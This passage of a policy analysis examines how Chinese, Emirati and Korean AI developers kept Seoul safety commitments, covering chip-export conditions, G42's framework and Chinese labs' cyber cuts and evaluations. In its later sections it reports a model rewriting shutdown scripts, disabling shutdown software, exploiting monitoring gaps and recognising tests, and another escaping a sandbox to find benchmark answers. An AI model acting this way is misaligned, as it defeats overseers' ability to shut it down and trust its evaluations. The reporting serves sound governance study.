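The known terms of the 2024 agreement don't include a safety framework, and they don't include all the steps G42 took to satisfy US officials. Chavez treats the removal of Huawei equipment, the sale of Chinese holdings and the screening of business partners against a US government list as the company's own decisions, although geopolitics influenced them.

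| Step | Where the duty comes from | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Chinese firms training models on Microsoft's technology | 2024 agreement | Microsoft |
| Restrict access to licensed chips in Microsoft's facility | US export licence | Microsoft and the Commerce Department |
| Remove Huawei equipment | G42's decision, under US pressure | Microsoft staff, who saw some of the work |
| Sell Chinese shareholdings | G42's decision, under US pressure | Outsiders, in part |
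| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments | Anyone |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Seoul commitments and G42's framework | G42 and any reviewer it hires |
| Track the location and use of US chips | G42's plan of 2026 | US and UAE governments, if G42 carries out the plan |

One entry could change if the agreement became public. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the agreement covers "data protection and responsible AI" alongside security and export controls, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it in similar terms. "Responsible AI" could mean anything from a statement of principles to a duty to test for biological risks. The specific duties that journalists and researchers have reported all concern who may use the technology and for what.

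### Which of the framework's promises are visible

When G42 published the framework, it had already named the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board, which is to oversee compliance and respond to incidents. Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, leads the board. The other members are the general counsel, the head of technology risk and the head of responsible AI. All four work for G42, and Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that develops its language models. He would therefore have to rule on whether his own company's models were safe to release.

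G42 also announced the launch of an X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that uses safety tests from Inception to measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This is more than most non-Western signatories have offered. G42 also promises in its framework to add safeguards, change a model's behaviour or limit its release when the model approaches a threshold, but a leaderboard cannot show whether it does.

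*Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* (Cabral, 2025) reported that G42 planned the rest in phases, setting up its governance and basic security in the first six months and expanding its monitoring and red-teaming in the next six. The company also promised yearly external reviews and public transparency reports, with the first of each due in about February 2026. A report with results for G42's own models would be the best evidence that the company applies its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute does not grade G42 in its index, so outsiders depend more on what the company discloses.

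More outsiders have looked at how G42 meets the chip conditions. Microsoft's staff visited its sites, CSIS researchers toured a data centre, and the Commerce Department had to be satisfied before it issued licences. G42 told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted over 100 security controls from a US government standard and that it paid particular attention to customers who train frontier models. CSIS found no evidence against G42's account of its security, but noted that many of the measures looked like ordinary commercial practice and might not stop a hostile state.

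A G42 executive complained to CSIS that complying with these controls had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser rules. G42 kept the controls anyway, presumably because it could lose its chips without them.

### The chips arrive

The US government approved the first chip exports under the partnership in September 2024, with restrictions on access and use. The chips went to a Microsoft-operated facility. Microsoft says its licences from the Biden administration allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, subject to updated safeguards. Microsoft called this approval a "first step" towards Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

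G42 itself stood to gain much more. Under a preliminary agreement between the two governments in May 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42. Chavez pointed out that Stargate UAE, the giant data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI and others, had no equivalent of the 2024 agreement with Microsoft. He expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to allow US inspections.

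In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on the security of technology supply chains. G42 then announced plans to build what it calls an assurance framework for American chips. The framework would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The chips would operate in a secure environment developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, with staff screening, access controls and constant logging. G42 also wants to use cryptography to track how much computing each customer does.

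The plan deals mostly with hardware and very little with models. Inspectors could use such a system to establish that an authorised customer trained a model on authorised chips in Abu Dhabi, but not whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The system could still provide some relevant evidence, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

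The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Emirati signatory, is also state-owned but had published no framework by December 2025. One would expect this difference if the agreement with Microsoft made G42 more diligent. Chavez reviewed four major AI deals between the United States and the Gulf, none of which involved the institute. He chose them for their structure and prominence, so the institute may have lesser-known contracts with US suppliers.

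The difference may have other causes. The institute gives away the weights of its Falcon models, and a developer cannot filter prompts or monitor use once other people run a model on their own computers. Several of the safeguards in G42's framework would therefore not work for the institute. To write an honest framework, the institute would have to state when it would stop releasing weights, which is its main way of publishing its work. G42 also sells services to banks and governments, which ask questions about risk that a research centre seldom has to answer.

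### Zhipu and the Entity List

Zhipu signed the same text as G42, but the US then restricted its access to American technology. The Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, a few weeks before Zhipu's framework was due in Paris. The department uses the list for organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need additional licences to supply listed companies and can use few of the usual exemptions, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025) about a later group of listings. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US government alleges Zhipu has military ties, which the company denies.

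The January 2025 listing probably weakened Zhipu's incentive to keep its Seoul promises, because the company had much less to lose in the United States once its supplies were restricted. Zhipu also could not easily regain access by behaving well, since a safety framework about biological weapons does not address an accusation of helping the Chinese military.

Zhipu may not have had much American access to protect. The United States requires licences for the most advanced chips if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese developer cannot avoid this requirement by testing its models more carefully. Conditions on chips and partnerships therefore cannot explain why Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed safety commitments, except perhaps as an attempt to stay on good terms with American investors and partners.

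The listing could also have had the opposite effect, since a company that the US government accuses of military ties has more need of a good reputation elsewhere, but there is little sign of this in Zhipu's record. The Future of Life Institute lowered Zhipu's overall grade from D to D- between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 reports, and gave it an F for risk assessment. But MiniMax and 01.AI, which were not part of the January 2025 listing, had not published frameworks by the end of 2025 either, so the listing is unlikely to be the main reason Zhipu failed to publish one.

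A Chinese developer could still use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power in a data centre abroad. CSIS warned that remote users could divert computing power this way even if the chips themselves stayed secure. The 2024 agreement is meant to prevent this at G42 by barring Chinese firms from training models on Microsoft's technology there.

In principle, the bureau could allow such rentals on condition that the developer ran safety tests. Zhipu would then benefit from showing that it had assessed its models for dangerous abilities, as it promised at Seoul. The bureau seems unlikely to do this, because US officials treat Chinese access to computing power as a danger in itself.

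### What happens when the condition changes

If access to chips explains G42's conduct, the company is likely to be strict about what its suppliers and licensing officials inspect, such as the location of chips, access to data centres and the background of staff. It is likely to be less thorough in testing its models for dangerous abilities, since nobody with power over its supplies asks for the results. The record so far fits this, but outsiders have also examined G42's hardware much more closely than its models.

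Under this explanation, adherence should also decay if the United States lifts the conditions. A partial test began on 10 July 2026, when the bureau eased its controls on the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows the country's government agencies and two UAE-based AI companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* identifies the companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

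The bureau still has leverage over G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts. To keep it, they must either become US companies by then or apply again, and the bureau will consider their compliance capabilities and track record. The bureau also still bans certain uses and users, so G42 cannot simply pass chips on to a company on the Entity List. Individual shipments will attract less scrutiny, but G42 could lose its whole status at once, so q has probably fallen while L remains high. If the bureau makes the approval permanent, that will be a better test of decay.

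The official reasons for the change may weaken G42's motive to work on its safety framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing the diversion of technology, and its promise of matching investments in American data centres, but does not mention the safety of AI models. G42's managers could reasonably conclude that they have access to chips for these three reasons and would not lose it by neglecting model safety.

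Political favour can also weaken a penalty, even a severe one, because a company with friends in government may doubt that officials would ever cut it off. The bureau promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm that G42 helped to found. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. The investment does not prove that the family's interests influenced the rule.

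Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that raising the UAE's US export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He could be right if easier access keeps Emirati data centres tied to American technology and rules. Emirati officials told CSIS that the US lead in technology was the key reason they were willing to break with China on AI. If Chinese chips caught up, the UAE would have less reason to accept the US conditions, even if US law stayed the same.

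Chavez describes how controls could also weaken more slowly. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change could comply with the rules, but the site would end up much larger than the one officials reviewed. A safety framework could weaken in the same way if a company makes a series of small improvements to a model and never counts any of them as a new model that needs testing.

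### Are these conditions about safety at all?

One objection is that in these deals the United States wants to keep its technology from China and has little interest in whether an Emirati model could help a terrorist. On this view, G42's compliance with chip rules is not evidence about its adherence to the Seoul commitments, because the two concern different dangers.

The objection is mostly right, but the two sets overlap on security. The Seoul commitments and the frameworks based on them also cover the theft of model weights. The access controls, staff screening and logging that G42 adopted to reassure US officials also make weights harder to steal. Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the partnership might involve exporting model weights, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" to keep them physically separate. Someone who stole a powerful model could remove its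 safeguards, so preventing theft reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse even when officials are worried only about Chinese theft.

Customer checks could help in a similar way, by letting G42 refuse customers who seem likely to misuse large models trained in its data centres. But a reputable customer can build a dangerous model by accident, and G42 can build one itself. No reported term of the 2024 agreement or the 2026 rule deals with either case.

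Export conditions could cover more than they do now. CSIS noted that they could secure commitments on responsible AI development as well as cybersecurity. For example, when G42 applies to keep its approval after April 2027, the bureau could require it to submit the external reviews that its framework already promises. G42 would then have a strong commercial reason to test its models for biological and cyber risks. Until a supplier or licensing authority asks for something like this, G42's chip agreements are much better evidence of how it protects its hardware than of how it treats the risks from its models.

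## Concern about the risks themselves

Some developers may sign safety pledges because their leaders think advanced AI could do terrible harm. A chief executive who believes that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or could escape its developers' control, has a reason to sign that does not depend on customers, officials or chip suppliers. That person would also want the company to keep the promises that make a disaster less likely, even if no one was checking.

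Statements of concern mostly commit a company to nothing, so conduct is better evidence for this explanation. A worried company can be expected to fund safety work that nobody has asked for, accept a weaker or later product for the sake of safety, and do so release after release. Between August and November 2026, several Chinese developers did some of this. The Korean and Emirati signatories provide weaker evidence, because Naver and G42 could have written their frameworks for any of the other reasons.

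### What an act can reveal

In the adherence inequality, concern is V, the value a company puts on lower risk. Nobody can observe V, but a company's choices put limits on it. If a company takes a precaution that costs K, then q × L + V must exceed K, so

**V > K − q × L**

A company that declines a precaution values the lower risk at no more than the precaution's cost minus the expected loss from skipping it. If the precaution costs 10 and the expected loss is 2, a company that takes it must value the lower risk at more than 8. If attention from regulators and journalists then raises the expected loss to 12, taking the precaution is no longer evidence of concern about the risk, because a company with no concern at all would take it too. The same is true if the precaution earns the company money, since its cost is then negative.

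The value a manager places on a precaution (V) varies from one precaution to another. A manager who is worried about the risks might place little value on publishing a framework, which prevents nothing by itself, and a lot on keeping hacking material out of a model's training data. The lack of a published framework is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to the risks than it looks.

### What leaders have said

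Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with less and less human help, would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for the whole world. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported his remarks in *The AI arms race has a new front*. His statement is more specific than what Zhipu's chief executive said at the Seoul signing.

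But the remark commits Zhipu to nothing, since it leaves the work to governments acting together. It is also close to the official Chinese position. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that AI safety is "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone". A founder could say what Tang said at no risk to himself, whether or not he feared self-improving AI.

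Another Chinese company has presented early work on self-improvement as an achievement. When Tencent launched its Hy4 model in November 2026, *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported that the model was preparing for recursive self-improvement. Hy4 and a Tencent research agent called Hyra 2.0 had together raised the training throughput of a small in-house model by 20.1%. This doesn't prove that Tencent's managers are unconcerned, since US developers also warn about self-improvement while working on it.

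Concern about extreme risks is easier to document among Chinese scientists than among company managers. Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an international statement in September 2024 urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. More recently, Thorbecke writes, a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of human control were already appearing. Some managers at Chinese developers may find this work persuasive.

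In the United States, some of the better evidence of concern inside AI companies comes from employees. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear that some unreleased models are too powerful to launch safely. Employees who share such fears with the press risk their careers, which makes the fears more believable. Employees in Beijing or Abu Dhabi would probably risk more by talking to reporters, so their silence would not show that they are unconcerned.

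### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot had signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese pledge when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. At the launch, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack software.

According to Moonshot's account, which Maier (2026) summarises in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking tool. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept ordinary coding tasks.

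Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run an attacker's code with the usual defences switched on. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

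These figures can support either a generous or a harsh view of the cuts. The released model fails 19% of the time, about twice the uncut model's 9.5%. But the uncut model scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model far better at hacking than the one Moonshot offered before.

The cuts seem to have done only modest commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it evidently remained useful to programmers. Moonshot probably lost some appeal to security teams, which use the same skills to find flaws in their own software. The company had itself argued that open models help such teams, so it gave up something it claimed to value.

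Moonshot also aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The cuts made a difference on this point, at least among open models, because they moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to behind it. V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% when Moonshot ran the same test on it.

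The principle could permit more dangerous releases as the frontier advances. Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If closed models become much better at hacking, Moonshot could publish a model that is much better at hacking a few months later and still satisfy its own rule. An alternative was already available in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer may have to restrict further development or release. Those lines depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

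Researchers can partly check the claim by testing the released model on similar flaws, since Moonshot has put the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They cannot check the size of the cut, because only Moonshot has the uncut version.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu had made a similar discovery in August. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its announced date for releasing the weights and published them on 28 August. The Chinese news site IT之家 quoted the company as saying that it had added two weeks of safety evaluation (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

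Zhipu also disclosed in the model card, the document that accompanied the weights, that cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests finding the flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.8. Zhipu had not previously published cyber results for GLM-5.2, so it was more open this time.

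A dangerous ability is also a selling point. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it said the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in 40-year-old code. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) repeated these figures as a mark of the model's quality. A customer who reads them in the model card may take them as a warning or as a product specification.

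The delay may not have cost Zhipu money either. The model was on sale through its GLM Coding Plan subscription from the start, so for two weeks anyone who wanted it had to pay for it. A company unworried about the risks might have chosen the same schedule for that reason alone, although two weeks is a short time to win subscribers.

The licence looks even more commercially motivated. Organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must undergo a security review before they can offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This condition covers the biggest cloud companies, which would compete with Zhipu's own paid service and already have large security teams, but not a small company that hosts the model carelessly or a criminal who runs a copy at home.

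The safety value of those two weeks depends on whether Zhipu changed anything during them and whether it would have withheld the weights if the evaluation had gone badly. A company with a safety framework would have written down in advance which results would lead it to withhold them.

### Tencent's system card

Tencent's case looks more like American practice. It published an 81-page system card for Hy4 with independent evaluations of frontier risks, and Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had done this before. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI did the evaluations before the model's release, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, as Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*.

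The measures were not expensive for a company of Tencent's size. It paid for staff time and two outside firms, and accepted some loss of hacking skill in Hy4. Moonshot's experience suggests that removing such data reduces the skill without eliminating it. Tencent tested Hy4 before the launch, but buyers could not read about the testing until afterwards. Customers could use the model through Tencent Cloud from 4 November, the day Tencent (2026) promised to release the system card and weights "in the coming days".

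Openness was easier for Tencent because Hy4 was behind its competitors. By Tencent's own figures, the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and a developer some way behind the leaders can expect fairly reassuring results from its tests for dangerous abilities. The real test of Tencent's openness would come if one of its models did worse on safety than its rivals.

Tencent said that its safety work on Hy4 focused on cybersecurity and biology. China's binding rules do not require developers to test for biological weapons, so the biology work is hard to attribute to Chinese regulators. Tencent may have gone further than the rules because people there worry about pandemics, or because they wanted to match what foreign readers expect in a system card, since Anthropic and OpenAI cover biology in theirs.

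Tencent plans to follow Hy4 with Hy4 flash, a faster and cheaper version. Cheaper models reach more people but get less press attention. If Tencent has outsiders test Hy4 flash separately, that would be some evidence that the system card was not just for a prestigious launch.

### DeepSeek's private and public tests

DeepSeek reportedly tested for self-replication and cyberattacks without publishing the results. A test that nobody knows about cannot impress customers or foreign governments, so the expected loss from skipping it is close to zero. V must therefore be larger than K in the formula above.

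DeepSeek's tests don't prove much about its concern for the risks. Testing a finished model costs little compared with training it, so slight concern, or even curiosity about the product, would be reason enough to do it. Regulators may also have asked for the tests privately. Zhang and colleagues mention the tests in only one sentence, citing a report, and they don't say what DeepSeek found or whether it changed a model as a result.

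DeepSeek took a more public step in November 2026, when it paid Concordia AI to test the 13 August version of its flagship model, V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

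Some of these findings were awkward for DeepSeek. Without guardrails (extra filters around the model), V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down, compared with 12% with guardrails. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk.

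Other findings were more reassuring. V4 Pro showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, and it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target without human help. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. Concordia AI also found it much safer than the version released in April.

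The shutdown figures need some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown-resistance tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the scenario as a game, so the true rate of shutdown resistance could be higher or lower.

Giving up a veto was a real concession, because a company that only wanted good publicity would prefer to see the results first, but it was a smaller concession than it seems. Concordia AI tested the model through the ordinary programming interface, and V4 Pro is open-weight, so any competent group could have run a similar study without permission, and some already had. The US research group FAR.AI had called the model's safeguards brittle. In late October a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to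 shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek could expect bad headlines whether or not it commissioned a report, and the commissioned report included some good news.

DeepSeek did little to exploit the report, which is evidence against publicity as the motive. Stan reports that the company did not answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment. DeepSeek may well have ordered the study before the October criticism, since a month would have been a short time to commission and complete it.

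The timing also limits what the test could achieve. The report appeared more than three months after the date of the version it covers, and by then people had been able to download V4 Pro's weights for months. DeepSeek had also released V4.1-Flash, which did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. An evaluation can prevent harm only if the developer gets the results while it can still change or withhold the model. Concordia AI's main warning was that V4 Pro breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way. If DeepSeek takes that seriously, the obvious responses are to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights, which nobody does reliably yet, or to stop publishing its strongest weights.

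### Alibaba's closed model

Alibaba has partly adopted the second response. According to Thorbecke, it introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping that version closed may matter more for safety than any of the other measures, because Alibaba retains control over how people use it.

Alibaba's decision to keep a strong model closed is the weakest evidence of concern. The company sells cloud services, and a model that customers can only rent from Alibaba brings in revenue that a free download does not, so this precaution may well make it money. Companies in the United States keep their best models closed for the same commercial reason, and people don't usually take that as a sign of fear. Keeping a model closed and also declining to sell access to it would be stronger evidence.

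### Pressure from outside

The five companies acted within a few months of each other, at a time when the pressure on them was also growing.

| 2026 | Company measures | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| July | – | CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 helped to build software attacks; the White House accuses Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips |
| August | Zhipu holds back the GLM-5.3 weights | Kimi K3 draws scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online |
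| September | – | China issues version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework |
| October | Moonshot cuts hacking data from K3.1 Pro | China drafts export controls on AI hacking tools; critics point to missing test results |
| November | Tencent publishes its system card; Concordia AI publishes its test of DeepSeek | Further criticism and talk of a general AI law |

Regulation would explain the emphasis on hacking. The draft export controls, which China proposed about a week before Moonshot's launch, would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that look for vulnerabilities. If officials treated publishing weights on a US website as an export, releasing an uncut K3.1 Pro might have been illegal. But Moonshot removed the data during training, so it must have decided before the draft came out. The draft could have influenced that decision only if officials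 had warned the company. Zhipu's delay came two months earlier still.

Liability is a weaker explanation. A developer is probably easier to sue or punish over a service it runs than over a file that a stranger downloaded and altered. Fear of lawsuits should make companies most careful with their hosted services, but Moonshot designed its cuts for the open release.

Concern for reputation is much harder to rule out, because each company had just received criticism on the point it then addressed. Zhipu published cyber results for GLM-5.3 weeks after CAISI noted that it had none for GLM-5.2. Moonshot announced its restraint two months after the sandbox escape. Tencent and DeepSeek published their outside evaluations after an analysis found that very few model releases came with a safety report.

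A more innocent explanation of the timing is that the models had become more dangerous. Zhipu's score on ExploitBench more than doubled between June and August, and Moonshot's uncut model solved almost three times as many exploit tasks as K3. A manager who thought in 2025 that talk of AI-driven cyberattacks was exaggerated could reasonably have changed his mind on seeing these results. V and q × L would then have risen together, and we cannot tell from the dates which of them led the companies to act.

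### The acts hardest to explain without concern

Moonshot's cuts are the best evidence of genuine concern. The company accepted a weaker product, had signed no pledge that required this, and probably made the decision before the draft rules appeared. It also published the figures that let critics call the cuts small. A company interested only in its image could have announced that it had filtered out hacking data without giving the percentages. Reputation may still have been a motive, and the 81% score suggests that the concern had limits.

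DeepSeek's private tests are the next strongest evidence of concern about the risks, if the report of them is accurate, because the company gained no publicity from them at the time. Its decision to let Concordia AI publish without a veto is somewhat weaker evidence, since outsiders were already publishing similar findings. Tencent's biological testing is also hard to explain by Chinese rules, but easy to explain by foreign expectations. Zhipu's delay and Alibaba's closed model suited the companies' business.

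None of the five has yet done this release after release. Zhipu and Moonshot each changed their practice with a single model, and both could reverse the change with the next. Competition makes that quite likely. If a rival publishes an uncut open model and takes Moonshot's customers, Moonshot will stand to lose more by making another cut, and a company with moderate concern about the risks may decide not to make one.

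Real concern would also explain the companies' safety work better than their decisions to sign commitments. Of these five companies, only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and its delay was among the less demanding measures. Moonshot, which has the strongest claim to have acted out of concern, signed no commitments.

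## What the signatories did afterwards

By December 2025, nineteen months after the Seoul summit, only Naver and G42 had published a safety framework, as all seven non-Western signatories had promised to do. Zhipu is the only one of the seven with a public record of changing a release for safety reasons, and it did so without a framework. The table shows each company's record on the three steps of adherence.

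| Signatory | Framework | Public test results for dangerous abilities | Public sign of acting on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Published in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Samsung | None by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| G42 | Published on 6 February 2025 | Announced a risk leaderboard; results for its own models unknown | Unknown |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
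| Zhipu | None by June 2026 | Cyber scores for GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, August 2026 |
| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

A company marked "Unknown" may still have tested its models in private. The December 2025 entries come from METR's count and would miss any framework that Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax or 01.AI published during 2026. Zhipu's record is fuller partly because Zhipu is the only one of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute grades.

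When Zhipu delayed the GLM-5.3 weights, a governance researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run on the host's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The trained refusals come with the weights, but people who host a model themselves can get around those too, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2. Most of these safeguards therefore protect Zhipu's paid service better than the open release it was delaying.

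### Counting the missing frameworks

As of December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to METR. Zhang and colleagues repeated METR's figures in their paper on China, so the paper is not an independent count. They presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

Of the eight companies without a framework, five are non-Western. That is five of seven non-Western signatories, against three of thirteen Western ones. Suppose the twelve published frameworks had fallen at random among the twenty companies. The chance that two or fewer would go to the seven non-Western ones is

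**P = Σₖ₌₀² C(12, k) × C(8, 7 − k) / C(20, 7) = 4,040 / 77,520 ≈ 0.05**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A gap this large would be fairly unusual by chance, but geography may stand in for something else. The Western signatories include most of the companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies had more reason to write a framework.

Western signatories also had legal reasons to adhere to their commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires every large developer of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the recent adherence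 in the West is therefore legal compliance, and the leading US companies have still weakened the commitments in their frameworks.

### Zhipu's two answers

The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 table lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the summer 2026 edition lists it as unpublished.

Each entry matches what Zhipu told the institute at the time. In its survey of companies, the institute asks signatories of the Seoul commitments to pick the highest of four descriptions that fits their framework. Zhipu picked "Published & Implementation in progress" for the winter 2025 edition and "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" for the summer 2026 edition. The four options were the same both times, so the question does not explain the change.

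Other evidence from late 2025 contradicts the first answer. In the same winter edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu to publicise its full safety framework, which makes little sense if the full framework was already public. A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, METR did not count Zhipu among the twelve developers that had published frameworks. The index's reviewers also gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks in both editions, which suggests they gave it little credit for the supposed document. Most likely, Zhipu never published a framework, and it is unclear why it first answered that it had.

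The mistake, if it was one, matters for other companies too. The institute's late 2025 table lists the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented and cites the companies' own survey responses as the source. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists, as METR did, but they can't easily check a company's claims about how fully it has implemented one.

### Zhipu's other survey answers

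Zhipu is still easier to assess than the other six because it answered the survey. Several of its answers changed between the two editions.

| Subject | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship | Commissioned none |
| Plan to keep advanced general AI under control | None yet, but working on it | Has one internally, unpublished |
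| Technical safety staff | 20 to 30, across three teams | 10 or more, in one "Safety Center" |
| Telling authorities if a model exceeds the company's own limit | Written policy to tell the regulator | The same |

The drop in staff may only reflect a different way of counting. In 2025 Zhipu included its evaluation and post-training teams, while in 2026 it named a single team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The answers on outside testing are also hard to compare. The two editions concern different releases, and the 2026 form still listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's current model, although the institute was by then assessing GLM-5. OpenAI's form was also outdated, but OpenAI answered for its newer model. Zhipu's answer does not indicate which model it covers.

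The policy of notifying the regulator applies to models that exceed the risk level at which the company's own framework bars release. Zhipu may have set such a level in an internal document, but it has not published one, so outsiders cannot tell when the policy would apply. Zhipu said it had not published its plan for controlling advanced AI because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions remained uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same conditions, and they published frameworks and then revised them.

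Zhipu also reported having all the emergency measures on the institute's list, including the ability to roll back a released model worldwide within twelve hours, a tested way to tighten safeguards quickly, a live drill in the past year, and contacts at government agencies for particular risks. A rollback does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. The institute's reviewers credited Zhipu with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

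### Did signing make a difference?

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. These three give the best available comparison of a Seoul signatory with similar companies that did not sign, because the same reviewers graded them all. All three signed the Chinese industry commitments, so the Seoul signature is one of the things that sets Zhipu apart.

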